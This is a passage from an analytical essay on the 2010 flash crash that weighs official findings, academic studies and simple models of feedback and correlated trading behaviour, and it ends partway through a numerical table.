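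The staffs did not name the seller, but Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, identifies it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. Only two single-day sales of E-minis in the previous twelve months had been as large, and the same company had made one of them. For that sale, it combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it used one algorithm, which responded only to volume, and the sale took about 20 minutes.

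The 9% target would not have looked reckless beforehand. Between 3 and 5 May, an average of about 5,900 contracts traded each minute. At that pace the algorithm would have sold about 530 a minute and taken two hours and twenty minutes to sell all 75,000. To sell them in 20 minutes at 9% of volume, it needed the market to trade about 42,000 contracts a minute, seven times that average.

High-frequency traders and market makers probably bought the first batches, along with some longer-term investors and arbitrageurs. By about 2:41, high-frequency traders together had bought roughly 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, a position worth about $180 million.

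### From 2:41 to the pause in futures trading

Between 2:41 and 2:44, high-frequency traders cut that position by aggressively selling about 2,000 contracts. An aggressive order trades at a price someone has already posted, so these sales used up bids that the large seller also needed. High-frequency traders bought and sold nearly 140,000 contracts in the same few minutes, about a third of all trading. The E-mini fell about 3%. Arbitrageurs spread the fall to the share market, and FOW reports that SPY also fell about 3%.

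As volume rose, the seller's algorithm sent orders faster, although the CFTC and SEC staffs doubted that longer-term buyers and arbitrageurs had absorbed the contracts it had already sold. Few such buyers were left, and high-frequency traders were largely trading with each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The staffs called this "hot potato" trading, in which firms that didn't want to keep the contracts they bought quickly resold them to other firms that didn't want to keep them either.

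Trading a contract between two firms does no harm if the price stays the same, but a firm in a hurry to resell will accept a slightly lower price. Each resale also adds to the trading volume, and the large seller's algorithm counted these trades the same way as purchases by a pension fund that meant to hold the contracts for years.

By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. About 55,000 contracts had traded in the previous 15 seconds. At that pace, the remaining buy orders would have lasted less than a third of a second.

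A safeguard on the exchange then paused trading. Many traders leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. One stop order can push the price low enough to set off the next, so Globex checks whether a chain of them would move the E-mini more than six index points, a little over half a percent. If so, it suspends trading for five seconds, during which traders can still send, change or cancel orders. Globex then reopens with an auction that sets a single starting price, as it does at the start of each trading day.

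Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The E-mini steadied and soon began to recover, and SPY followed. The staffs concluded that selling pressure had eased during the pause and interest in buying had grown. Five seconds is a long time for software that sends orders within thousandths of a second. The timing makes it plausible that the pause helped, but there was only one such pause that afternoon, and low prices might have attracted buyers anyway after a fall of more than 5%.

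### How individual shares fell further

Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds kept falling after futures had begun to recover. Firms that post buying and selling prices for shares often program their systems to stop after an unusually large price move, and many of those systems stopped at around 2:45. Traders then had to decide whether the prices were real or caused by faulty data, check their own losses, and consider whether the exchanges might later cancel some of their trades. Some firms came back with a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, others handled orders manually, and a significant number withdrew completely.

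Other firms normally fill small investors' orders themselves instead of sending them to an exchange. That afternoon they began sending most of these orders to the public exchanges, where bids were disappearing. Some were stop-loss orders, the share-market version of the stop orders described above. Once a share's price triggers a stop-loss order, the order usually becomes an instruction to sell at any available price.

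For some shares, almost the only bids left were stub quotes. A market maker that must post prices but doesn't want to trade might bid one cent for a share and ask $100,000, expecting no trades at either price. On 6 May, some orders had no better price available, and trades went through at one cent and at $100,000.

Such trades were a very small part of the market. The CFTC and SEC staffs counted about 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00, for more than $56 billion, and over 98% of them traded within 10% of their 2:40 price. After the close, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator agreed to cancel about 20,000 trades made at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 level. An investor whose stop-loss order had sold a share for 55% less than its 2:40 price still bore the loss.

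Kirilenko and colleagues cite work by Ananth Madhavan, who found that exchange-traded funds accounted for a disproportionate share of the cancelled trades. He also found that the funds that traded at stub-quote prices tended to be those whose trading was split among many venues.

### What each program responded to

Most of the traders behaved in ways that would have made sense on an ordinary day. High-frequency firms keep their code secret, so the inputs listed for them in the table are inferred from how they traded.

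| Trader or order | Main input | Response on 6 May | Why the rule made sense alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large seller's algorithm | Contracts traded in the previous minute | Sent orders faster as volume rose | Selling a small share of volume usually keeps price impact low |
| High-frequency traders | Prices, orders and their own holdings | Bought early, then resold, largely to one another | A firm that earns tiny profits per trade cannot afford a large falling position |
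| Futures market makers | Prices and their own holdings | Bought a limited amount | No rule obliged them to buy, and each extra contract added risk |
| Arbitrageurs | The gap between futures and share prices | Bought futures and sold shares | Gains on one side should cover losses on the other |
| Firms posting share prices | The size of price moves and their own losses | Paused, widened their prices or withdrew | Sudden large moves may come from bad data |
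| Stop-loss orders | The share's latest price | Sold at the best price available | They limit an investor's loss when buyers are close by |

Most of these rules include an assumption about other people. The large seller assumed that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. A high-frequency trader could safely hold contracts for a few seconds only if somebody would then buy them. An investor with a stop-loss order at $38 expected to receive about $38.

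On 6 May, one program's response often made another program's assumption false. Resales among high-frequency traders raised volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. Arbitrage spread the fall in futures to the share market, where the systems of firms posting prices then stopped. Stop-loss orders were left to sell into an almost empty order book. No single rule in the table accounts for this sequence, and testing any one program on an ordinary day's market data would probably have found nothing wrong.

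### The trading records

Kirilenko and colleagues used audit-trail data, the exchange's confidential record of every completed trade. For each trade, it listed the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the size, the time to the nearest second, the trade's place in the sequence within that second, and which side had accepted a price already in the order book. The data excluded orders that never traded, so the researchers could not see traders withdraw bids.

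No account carried an official label such as "market maker", so the authors based their six categories on each account's trading volume and holdings. To count as an intermediary, a label that covers both high-frequency traders and market makers, an account had to meet three conditions over 3 to 5 May:

- It traded at least 10 contracts on one of the days.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume.
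- Its minute-by-minute holdings typically stayed within 0.5% of its daily volume of where they ended the day.

An account that traded 50,000 contracts a day could therefore end the day up or down by about 2,500 contracts, but during the day its position had to stay mostly within about 250 contracts of where it ended.

Both groups kept their labels on 6 May, whatever they did that day. Applying the test again would have removed any high-frequency firm that panicked and ended up with a huge position, and the remaining firms would have looked calm.

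High-frequency traders' share of volume fell from 34.2% over the previous three days to 28.6% on 6 May, but total volume more than doubled, so their own trading rose from about 820,000 contracts a day to about 1.46 million. Opportunistic traders, a category that includes arbitrageurs, increased their share from 30.8% to 40.1%.

#### Limits on holdings

High-frequency traders' combined position never went much above 4,000 contracts in either direction on any of the four days. In their slides, Kirilenko and colleagues put the maximum at 4,500. Market makers never went beyond 1,500, and the two groups together stayed below 6,000. These are observed maximums, and the researchers did not have the firms' internal limits. But the maximums hardly changed on 6 May, as one would expect if firms had set limits and kept to them.

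Between 2:32 and the pause, fundamental sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. Even if high-frequency traders and market makers had started with no contracts and together built up a position of 6,000, they would have absorbed less than a fifth of that gap. Opportunistic traders absorbed most of it, probably because many of them were selling shares at the same time, which reduced their risk. Those share sales help to explain why the fall reached the share market so quickly.

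The two groups of intermediaries also behaved differently just before the pause. High-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts as prices fell sharply. Market makers kept what they had bought earlier and began to sell only after trading resumed.

#### Did high-frequency traders change their behaviour?

To answer this, the authors examined how each group's holdings changed from one second to the next, using the equation

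Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t−1) + δy(t−1) + Σ β(i) × Δp(t−i)

where y(t) is the group's holdings in second t, Δy(t) is the change in them during that second, and Δp is the change in price, measured in quarter-point steps called ticks. The sum runs from i = 0, the current second, to i = 20, twenty seconds earlier. α is a constant, and φ and δ allow for the group's recent trading and existing position. The coefficients β(i) measure how holdings move with current and past prices. The authors then allowed every coefficient to take different values while prices were falling, from 2:32 to 2:45:28, and while they recovered, from 2:45:33 to 3:08.

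The table gives the change in holdings in the same second as a one-tick fall in price, in contracts, calculated from their estimates.

| Group | Outside the crash | While prices fell | While prices recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | −31 | −33 | +9 |
| Market makers | +15 | +1 | +1 |

While prices collapsed, high-frequency traders' holdings dropped with the price at almost exactly the usual rate. Only one of their 21 price coefficients changed by a statistically significant amount, which is about what chance would produce. This result is the basis for the paper's main finding that the most active traders did not change their pattern during the collapse. Market makers did change theirs. Their immediate buying nearly disappeared as prices fell, and they responded to price changes seconds later instead. High-frequency traders' pattern changed during the recovery, when their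 holdings tended to drop as prices rose.

The finding is good evidence that high-frequency traders did not panic or switch off, but it does not show that they were harmless. They usually sold in the same second as prices fell. On 5 May other traders could easily absorb those sales. Just before 2:45:28 on 6 May, fewer than 1,050 bids were left for all sellers, so the same behavior could do much more damage.

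The result is also less precise than "did not change" suggests. The estimate for falling prices has a standard error of about 7 contracts, so the true response could have been from about 19 to 47 contracts per tick. The equation explains only about 2% of the variation in high-frequency traders' holdings, so most of their second-by-second trading was unrelated to the price changes in the equation. The paper does not claim that the price changes caused the trading, since each affects the other.

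#### Trading ahead of price changes

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether stale-quote sniping could explain why traders who make money by buying and selling quickly would sell as prices fall. A quote is stale when the price has begun to move elsewhere but the trader who posted it hasn't updated it yet. A faster trader sells to them at the old price, then buys back a moment later at the new, lower one.

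On 3 to 5 May, high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of all aggressive selling at the best bid, but for 55% of the last 100 contracts sold at each best bid before it dropped. Once the bid had dropped, their share of aggressive selling in the first 100 contracts at the new price was only 15%. Sniping would produce this pattern, but so could trading on private information.

On 6 May the pattern was similar but weaker. High-frequency traders accounted for 26% of aggressive selling at the best bid and 39% of the last 100 contracts before a drop. Opportunistic traders' share of those last contracts rose from 21% to 34%, so a wider group of traders was taking the final bids at each price that day. In calm trading, a high-frequency trader who takes the last bid probably makes a price change happen a second or two earlier than it would have anyway, but when buyers have stopped replacing their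 bids, the same trade lets the price fall to the next level.

### The volume loop

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post published the day after the official findings, interprets them as a case of positive feedback, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. For the seller's algorithm, the feedback would come from trading volume. The algorithm sells contracts, high-frequency traders resell them, the resales add to volume, and the higher volume makes the algorithm sell more.

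A simple model shows when this settles down and when it runs away. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from the trading records. Suppose other traders exchange U contracts a minute for reasons unrelated to the sale. The algorithm sells S contracts in a minute, and each of them leads to h further contracts of resale before somebody keeps it. Total volume is then U + (1 + h) × S, and the algorithm's next order is

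next S = 0.09 × [U + (1 + h) × S]

Each contract sold therefore adds 0.09 × (1 + h) contracts to the next minute's order. If that number is below 1, the order settles at

S = 0.09 × U / [1 − 0.09 × (1 + h)]

With no resale (h = 0), the order settles at about 10% of U, slightly more than 9% because the algorithm counts its own sales as volume. With h = 5, it settles at about 20% of U. When h is above about 10, each contract sold adds more than one contract to the next order, and the orders grow without limit. The table shows the first minutes for U = 20,000.

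| Contracts sold in | h = 0 | h = 5 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Minute 2 | 1,960 | 2,770 | 3,910 |
| Minute 3 | 1,980 | 3,300 | 6,370 |
| Minute 5 | 1,980 | 3,730 | 12,630 |
| Minute 7 | 1,980 | 3,860 | 21,190 |
| Approximate time to sell 75,000 | 38 minutes | 20 minutes | 7 minutes |

The seller follows the same rule and has the same number of contracts to sell in all three columns. The columns differ in how often other firms resell, which the seller neither controls nor observes. A manager who tested the algorithm in a market where h was usually 2 would see orders settle at about 12% of other traders' volume and might reasonably conclude that the algorithm was safe.

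The official figures suggest that the loop was weaker than the 9% rule implies, though it clearly could have worked this way. High-frequency traders accounted for 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, about a third of the volume, so total volume was roughly 420,000 contracts. Nine percent of that is about 38,000, but the algorithm sold only about 35,000 contracts in the whole period from 2:32 to 2:45, so it must have been well behind its target during the steepest part of the fall. Some of the volume also came from frightened investors, arbitrageurs and others who might have traded just as much without the sale, and nobody has measured h directly.

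The algorithm still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and it finished at about 2:51. It sold more than 7,000 contracts a minute after the pause, compared with about 2,700 a minute before it. Prices still rose, because enough people now wanted to buy.

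## What caused the flash crash: the competing accounts

The large seller placed more than half of its 75,000 contracts after prices had begun to recover. Anyone who blames the sale for the crash has to explain why prices rose while it continued. Other proposed causes are a break in the link between futures and shares, one-sided order flow, late price reports, and a London trader who placed orders he meant to cancel.

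### The large seller

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, answered the official report on 1 October 2010. It put the sale at 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and at less than 5% of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The seller was hedging part of a $75 billion portfolio and sold in small pieces, and other traders did not know the size of the whole order. CME considered the order legitimate and placed in the usual way. CME had a reason to defend its market because it earns its money from futures trading, but its figures are consistent with the official ones.

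Net positions are a better guide than share of volume to how hard a sale was to absorb on 6 May, because so much of the volume came from firms passing contracts back and forth. In FOW's summary of the official report, fundamental sellers together sold about 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, and fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. Both figures were at least ten times the usual level. The large seller's 35,000 contracts were 44% of that net selling and exceeded the gap of about 30,000 between the two groups. But other investors sold the remaining 45,000, and the gap would also have closed without two-thirds of those sales.

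Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimated how far an order of this size should have moved the price. They fitted a formula to about 400,000 orders in individual US shares and applied it to five market crashes:

fall ≈ 0.05% × (W / $40 million)^(1/3) × (σ / 2%)^(4/3) × q

W is the market's daily dollar volume in 2005 prices, σ is its daily volatility, and q is the order as a percentage of daily volume. In the month before the crash, futures and shares together traded about $293 billion a day, or $264 billion in 2005 prices. Daily volatility was 1.07%, and the order was 1.49% of daily volume. The formula gives a fall of 0.05% × 18.75 × 0.434 × 1.49, or about 0.61%.

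Because of the cube root, selling 1% of a day's volume moves the price ten times as far in a market with a thousand times the volume, if volatility is the same. Most people would expect the busier market to absorb the order more easily. The usual method in finance assumes that selling 0.03% of the value of all US shares lowers prices by 0.03%. Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate is about twenty times higher, but still far short of the actual fall of 5.12%. Under other assumptions about volatility and how closely the markets are linked, their estimates range from 0.44% to 2.91%.

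Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that prices fell further than the 0.61% their formula predicted because the selling was so fast. Two earlier orders of similar size had taken five and six hours, about fifteen times as long. In a theoretical model they developed with a co-author, traders take very rapid selling as a sign that terrible news is coming, and prices collapse at once. When the news does not come, prices rebound even though the selling continues, which would answer CME's point about the rally. The model makes temporary price impact proportional to speed, and fifteen times 0.61% is about 9%, which is more than the actual fall. It is hard to test this explanation on one crash, since it gives 0.6% without the speed adjustment and 9% with it, and Kyle and Obizhaeva call this part of their discussion speculative. Their formula also predicted too small a fall for the other very fast crash in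 their sample, in October 1987, when futures dropped 22% after large sell orders at the opening. It predicted a fall of about 6% from the investor George Soros's order alone, and about 14% once they added a pension fund's order and some contracts sold by mistake.

How the algorithm placed its orders also matters. According to Business Insider's *What actually caused 2010 "Flash Crash"* (2016), traders argued at the time about reports that the order had been split into many small offers resting in the order book. Resting offers don't use up bids, so they push the price down less than aggressive sales do. In other descriptions, the algorithm used both kinds of order.

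Some evidence suggests that market stress alone was not enough to cause the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled more messages than on any previous day. Prices and trading volumes followed much the same course on both days until the point when the crash began on 6 May, but trading on 9 August stayed orderly. This is only one comparison. Aldrich and colleagues conclude that stress combined with the large sale is enough to explain the crash.

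### The break between futures and shares

Arbitrageurs normally connect a seller of E-minis to buyers in the share market. If they stop, the seller has to rely on whoever is trading E-minis at that moment. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, argue that this happened on 6 May. They compared trading records from the seller, Waddell & Reed, with order-book data sampled every 25 milliseconds.

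Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that arbitrage between E-minis and SPY failed at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, and resumed at about 2:53:33. When the gap was widest, according to Yueshen's INSEAD Knowledge article *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, a trader could have bought E-minis for over 1% less than other people were bidding for SPY. The seller, which many people blamed for the crash, kept selling through those minutes. Menkveld and Yueshen put its extra cost at between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, roughly 2.4% to 5.6% of the order, which would make it one of the crash's larger victims.

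The timing of the break limits how much it can explain. Yueshen describes it as coming just before the crash, but the E-mini had already dropped about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. A break at 2:44:27 could have deepened the last and steepest part of the fall and slowed the recovery in futures, but something else started the decline. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive.

Aldrich and colleagues studied the same link by measuring how orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange in New Jersey changed in the milliseconds after each E-mini price change in Chicago. Until the pause, SPY orders reacted as usual, after 7 or 8 milliseconds. Light needs almost 4 milliseconds to cover the distance. After trading resumed, the reaction disappeared and did not return until about 2:55. So programs in the two markets were still responding to each other during the minute when, by Menkveld and Yueshen's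 estimate, the arbitrage had already failed.

Limits on risk could reconcile the two results. An arbitrageur who buys E-minis in Chicago and sells SPY elsewhere holds both positions until prices swing back and the trades can be reversed. The positions offset each other, but each counts towards limits agreed with the firms that guarantee the arbitrageur's trades. In ordinary trading, prices move both ways and the positions stay small. On 6 May prices moved one way for minutes, and Aldrich and colleagues conjecture that too few arbitrageurs had enough capital left to close even a very profitable gap. If they are right, the fall in futures caused the break, which then made matters worse for anyone still selling futures.

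### One-sided order flow

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara focus on the kind of orders that market makers received before the crash. Their measure, VPIN, estimates how one-sided trading is. It divides trading into buckets of equal volume, so that a busy minute counts for more than a quiet one, and averages the imbalance across recent buckets:

VPIN = average of |purchases − sales| / bucket size

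As with net order flow, a trade counts as a purchase or a sale depending on whether the buyer or the seller was the impatient side. If a bucket of 50,000 contracts contains 35,000 sales and 15,000 purchases, its imbalance is 20,000/50,000, or 0.4. Market makers who face such one-sided flow may post smaller orders, leave the market, or start selling. Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN was exceptionally high before the crash and proposed it as a warning signal.

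Andersen and Bondarenko recalculated VPIN and found that it peaked after the crash. They also found that most of its apparent ability to forecast turbulence came from a mechanical link with trading volume. One problem is that VPIN, as Easley and colleagues calculate it, uses price changes to estimate which trades were purchases and which were sales, so a sharp fall makes trading look one-sided almost automatically. Easley and colleagues disputed the criticism, but it seriously weakens the claim that VPIN gave advance warning. It is a weaker objection to the idea that market makers retreat from one-sided selling. Kirilenko's team found independent evidence of that retreat in the account records, where market makers' immediate buying nearly vanished during the fall.

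Aldrich and colleagues also found that resting sell orders outnumbered resting buy orders by far more than usual in the half-hour before the crash. Several days in late April and early May had a similar imbalance and no crash, so an alarm based on it would have gone off on those days too.

### Navinder Sarao's orders

On 21 April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London. The US Justice Department brought criminal charges against him and the CFTC brought civil charges, both based on the claim that he had engaged in spoofing (farmdoc daily, 2015). A spoofer places orders with no intention of trading, to mislead others about supply or demand, and cancels them before anyone can accept. A large group of sell orders suggests that the price is about to fall. If others lower their prices in response, the spoofer can buy cheaply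 and resell once the false orders are gone.

According to the criminal complaint, Sarao's program most often placed 600 contracts at each of four prices, from the fourth-best offer to the seventh-best, for a total of 2,400. At that distance from the best price, the orders were visible but unlikely to trade. The CFTC alleged that the E-mini's price dropped while the program ran and typically rebounded when he switched it off. The agency cited at least twelve such days, including 6 May.

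The CFTC valued Navinder Sarao's false orders on 6 May at about $170 million to over $200 million. For a period they made up 20% to 29% of all resting sell orders and were nearly as large as all resting buy orders combined. Nautilus' *Why the Cause of the 2010 Stock Market Flash Crash Really Matters* (2015) quotes the CFTC's complaint as alleging that his activity "directly contributed" to the crash. His share of the order book does not show how much of the 5% fall, if any, his orders caused.

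Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020 a federal judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement. Prosecutors, who credited his cooperation, had not asked for more time in prison. His plea establishes that he deceived other traders, but it is weak evidence about how far he moved the market on 6 May, since a person can be guilty of spoofing whether or not a crash follows.

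Aldrich and colleagues tested the larger claim against data on the best ten prices on each side of the book. They confirmed that the imbalance on 6 May was at the fifth price level and beyond, while the first four levels looked fairly balanced. This fits the prosecutors' description of Sarao's orders. They then took 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011 and measured whether an excess of sell orders at each level predicted the price change over the next five seconds:

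r(t) = β₀ + β₁ × d(t−1) + error

where r is the five-second price change and d is the number of contracts offered minus the number bid. For the fourth to seventh levels, they estimated that 2,400 extra sell orders lowered the price by 0.0135 hundredths of a percent. The fall on 6 May was about 500 hundredths of a percent. When they left 6 May out of the sample, the effect was smaller still and no longer statistically significant. A more elaborate model, which let prices, trades and resting orders affect each other for about two minutes, also gave effects of no more than about two-hundredths of one hundredth of a percent.

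Comparing 0.0135 with 500 is a little unfair to the prosecutors, because the 0.0135 covers only five seconds. If the same false orders stood for two hours and their effect accumulated in each of the 1,440 five-second intervals, the total would be about 19 hundredths of a percent, or 0.19%. That is small next to a 5% fall, but it is about a third of Kyle and Obizhaeva's first estimate of the price fall from a sale worth more than twenty times as much.

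The CFTC's expert, Terrence Hendershott, had studied how imbalances affected prices and reached the opposite conclusion. In the comparison closest to his, Aldrich and colleagues found an effect of similar size in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. This narrows the disagreement about the data. Aldrich and colleagues also concede that they cannot rule out algorithms that monitored deeper levels of the order book and withdrew in response. An average over 34 mostly ordinary days is a poor test of how such programs behave when bids are disappearing. The Business Insider commentary also criticises Aldrich and colleagues for saying too little about the withdrawal of market makers.

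CME Group (2015) took a more definite position in its response to the Sarao case, stating that it had concluded "along with regulators" that the futures market did not cause the crash. The official report, however, starts its sequence of events with a sale of futures. In an earlier analysis, CME Group had pointed out that at the height of the crisis E-mini prices moved within a range as narrow as a fifth of SPY's. This is evidence that the futures market stabilized sooner, but it doesn't show where the fall began.

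### Late price reports

Aldrich and colleagues also found a fault in the data traders received. About 18% of SPY's volume that day was traded away from the public exchanges and reported by firms to a shared feed. From about 2:42:45, some of these reports were late, and the delay grew steadily to 90 seconds. The rules at the time required firms to label a report as late only once it was 90 seconds old. For three and a half minutes, the feed therefore mixed current prices with old, higher ones, and SPY seemed to jump back and forth between them.

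Aldrich and colleagues counted 878 quarter-second intervals on 6 May in which reported SPY prices differed by more than 50 cents, and no more than one on any other day in their sample. Market makers' programs may have stopped trading because they no longer had a reliable price, which would have been sensible. But the late reports may have been only a symptom of heavy trading, and Aldrich and colleagues call their observations preliminary.

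The delay started after prices had begun to drop sharply, so it cannot be the original cause, but it does complicate the account of the recovery. In their data, the market kept falling for about 15 seconds after E-mini trading resumed, and began to rise when the late reports also paused for about five seconds. Labels for the late reports appeared nearly half a minute after that, too late to have started the rebound.

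### Simulated crashes

Researchers can use a simulated market to explore what might have happened on 6 May without the large seller. Aldrich and colleagues built one with a single asset and an order book ten prices deep. One agent stands for all ordinary traders. When it acts, it trades one contract 40% of the time and otherwise adds an order to the book, choosing to buy or sell at random. Two more agents represent high-frequency traders. If the price has dropped by at least two ticks over the last two steps, they fill every buy order at the best bid and then post new orders to buy one tick lower. They do the reverse when the price rises.

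Each run lasts 100,000 steps, or about 17 minutes at the pace of messages in the real market. A run counts as a crash if the price moves by 5% in either direction within about a minute. Aldrich and colleagues varied how often the ordinary agent acted, with 100 runs for each setting. To simulate the large seller's pressure, they then raised the ordinary agent's chance of selling from 50% to 54%, for both trades and new orders.

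| Chance that the ordinary agent acts at each step | Runs with a crash, no large seller | Runs with a crash, large seller added |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 60% | 45% | 54% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 30% | 70% | 81% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |

In this model, the seller is neither necessary nor sufficient for a crash. Removing the seller makes crashes less common, but the absence of ordinary traders has a much larger effect. With 100 runs per setting, some of the gaps between the two columns could be due to chance, although the column with the seller is higher in every row.

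At the 50% setting, the model produces a crash in more than half of all 17-minute periods, so its percentages are useless as estimates of real risk. The two fast traders have no limit on their holdings, though the real firms appear to have had one, and their rule almost guarantees that they will push the price down together when nobody else is trading. Aldrich and colleagues call this rule stylised and do not claim that real high-frequency firms follow it. Because no agent looks at the deeper levels of the order book, the model cannot test whether Sarao's orders mattered. It also has no share market, so it cannot test Menkveld and Yueshen's account.

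Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014) used a simulated order book to find out which data would warn of a crash. They tested several indicators on the simulated market and then on real orders from two futures exchanges, labeled by user. Their best indicators gave a reliable signal about one minute ahead, which might be long enough for an automatic safeguard to respond but hardly long enough for a person.

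### What depends on the official version

The Nautilus article calls the choice between Waddell & Reed and Sarao "the wrong question to ask". It compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant, where many parts affect each other quickly and a small disturbance can spread in ways nobody planned. I take the comparison literally in one respect, which is that we can infer little about the size of the trigger from the size of the fall.

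Whichever account is right, most of the fall in prices came from how other traders responded. At an ordinary pace, the large sale should have lowered prices by well under 3%, and Sarao's orders by much less. Other traders caused the rest of the fall by reselling quickly, reaching their limits or withdrawing. The trading account records show the reselling and the limits being reached, whatever started the selling. Prices then recovered without any news.

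The accounts differ over which responses mattered. Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that traders inferred bad news from the speed of the sale, while Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the crash developed when arbitrageurs stopped responding. Spoofing also works only through other traders' reactions, but if Sarao caused the crash, it would fit interactive failure less well, because his orders were unacceptable on their own. Late price reports would change this interpretation most. If many programs withdrew because they all received the same confusing prices, that part of the crash was a correlated failure, even if the programs differed in other ways.

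The volume loop depends heavily on the official version, because it requires the seller's algorithm to have sped up enough to drive prices down. That seems unlikely if, as CME reported, the algorithm made less than 5% of sales in the steepest minutes. The benefit of the five-second pause is also less certain than the official report suggests. If prices kept falling for another 15 seconds, the pause may have helped only indirectly, for example by giving firms time to catch up with their late reports.

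## How correlated and interactive failure differ

The funds that lost money in August 2007 held much the same shares, while the traders whose orders drove prices down on 6 May 2010 were doing quite different jobs. This contrast holds despite the disputes over the 2010 crash. The table follows the unwind hypothesis for 2007 and the official report for 2010, though the doubts about both accounts still apply.

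| | August 2007 | 6 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Probably one large fund closing its portfolio quickly | A sale of 75,000 futures contracts in a nervous market, though researchers dispute how much it mattered |
| Likeness of agents | High among the funds that lost | Low across the market, high within groups such as the 16 high-frequency accounts |
| Channel of spread | Prices of shares the funds held in common | Prices, trading volume, arbitrage between futures and shares, and vanishing bids |
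| Speed | Three or four days | About half an hour, with the steepest fall in under five minutes |
| Who lost | Funds whose portfolios resembled the first seller's | People who sold in the wrong minutes, including the large seller |
| Sign of recovery | A partial rebound on Friday 10 August | Most prices back near their starting level by 3:08 p.m. |
| What a test of one agent alone would have shown | A profitable strategy with small daily swings | A program that sells a modest share of trading volume |

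Khandani and Lo infer that in August 2007 the portfolios that overlapped most with the first seller's lost the most, so someone who knew every fund's positions and leverage on 3 August could probably have ranked the funds by likely loss before the heavy selling began. Similar information would not have helped much on 6 May 2010. In *The Global Financial Markets*, a 2011 review for the British government, Cliff and Northrop write that who won and who lost that afternoon was in many cases almost random. The exchanges cancelled some trades and let others stand, so some traders were left with large losses while others had to give up large profits.

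Testing one agent alone would have missed the danger in both 2007 and 2010, because such a test cannot measure how closely the agent resembles the others or how they will react to what it does. Resemblance and reaction are each described by different mathematics.

### Likeness in numbers

Take N traders who each buy or sell some amount. Let σ² be the variance of one trader's order, and let r be the correlation between the orders of any two traders. The variance of the average order is

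variance of average = σ² × [(1 − r)/N + r]

The formula comes from adding N variances of σ² and N × (N − 1) covariances of rσ², then dividing the total by N². As N grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, while the second, which is the risk floor, does not change.

With 100 traders and r = 0.5, the bracket equals 0.505. For N independent traders it would equal 1/N, so these 100 are equivalent to 1/0.505, or about two, independent traders. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

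| Correlation r | 10 agents are worth | 100 agents are worth | 10,000 agents are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even with a correlation of 0.01, which few people would notice in data, 10,000 agents are equivalent to at most 100 independent ones. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language models as traders, predicts a similar limit for them.

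The effect on prices can be large. Suppose each of 100 traders places orders with a standard deviation of 100 contracts. The standard deviation of their combined order is 1,000 contracts if they are independent and about 7,100 if r is 0.5. At the price impact used earlier, 0.0005 points per contract, the typical price move goes from half a point to about three and a half points, although each trader's orders vary no more than before.

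Improving each agent can therefore make the population worse. Suppose 100 independent forecasters, each with an error variance of 1, are replaced with 100 copies of a better one, whose errors have half the variance but a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The variance of the average error rises from 0.01 to about 0.25. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), a preprint about AI financial advisers, cites a related result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared algorithm can lower overall welfare even when it is more accurate than the alternatives.

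The formula measures variance, or how much orders move around their average, so a mistake that every agent makes all the time, such as always overvaluing one company, adds nothing to the result. It also covers only one round, before any agent has reacted to the others.

### Response in numbers

For reactions, let A and B be the contracts that two types of trader sell in one round because of some shock. Suppose each type, left to itself, would sell half as much in the next round, and that each type's selling also makes the other type sell 0.8 times as much. The figures are invented. Then

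next A = 0.5 × A + 0.8 × B

next B = 0.8 × A + 0.5 × B

The four coefficients form a matrix. Those on its diagonal, 0.5 and 0.5, describe how each type behaves alone, and the other two describe how the types affect each other. If type A starts by selling 100 contracts, the selling develops like this:

| Round | Type A, on its own | Type A, with B present | Type B | Both types together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
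| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| 2 | 25 | 89 | 80 | 169 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 108.5 | 111.2 | 219.7 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 185.5 | 185.8 | 371.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 689 | 689 | 1,379 |

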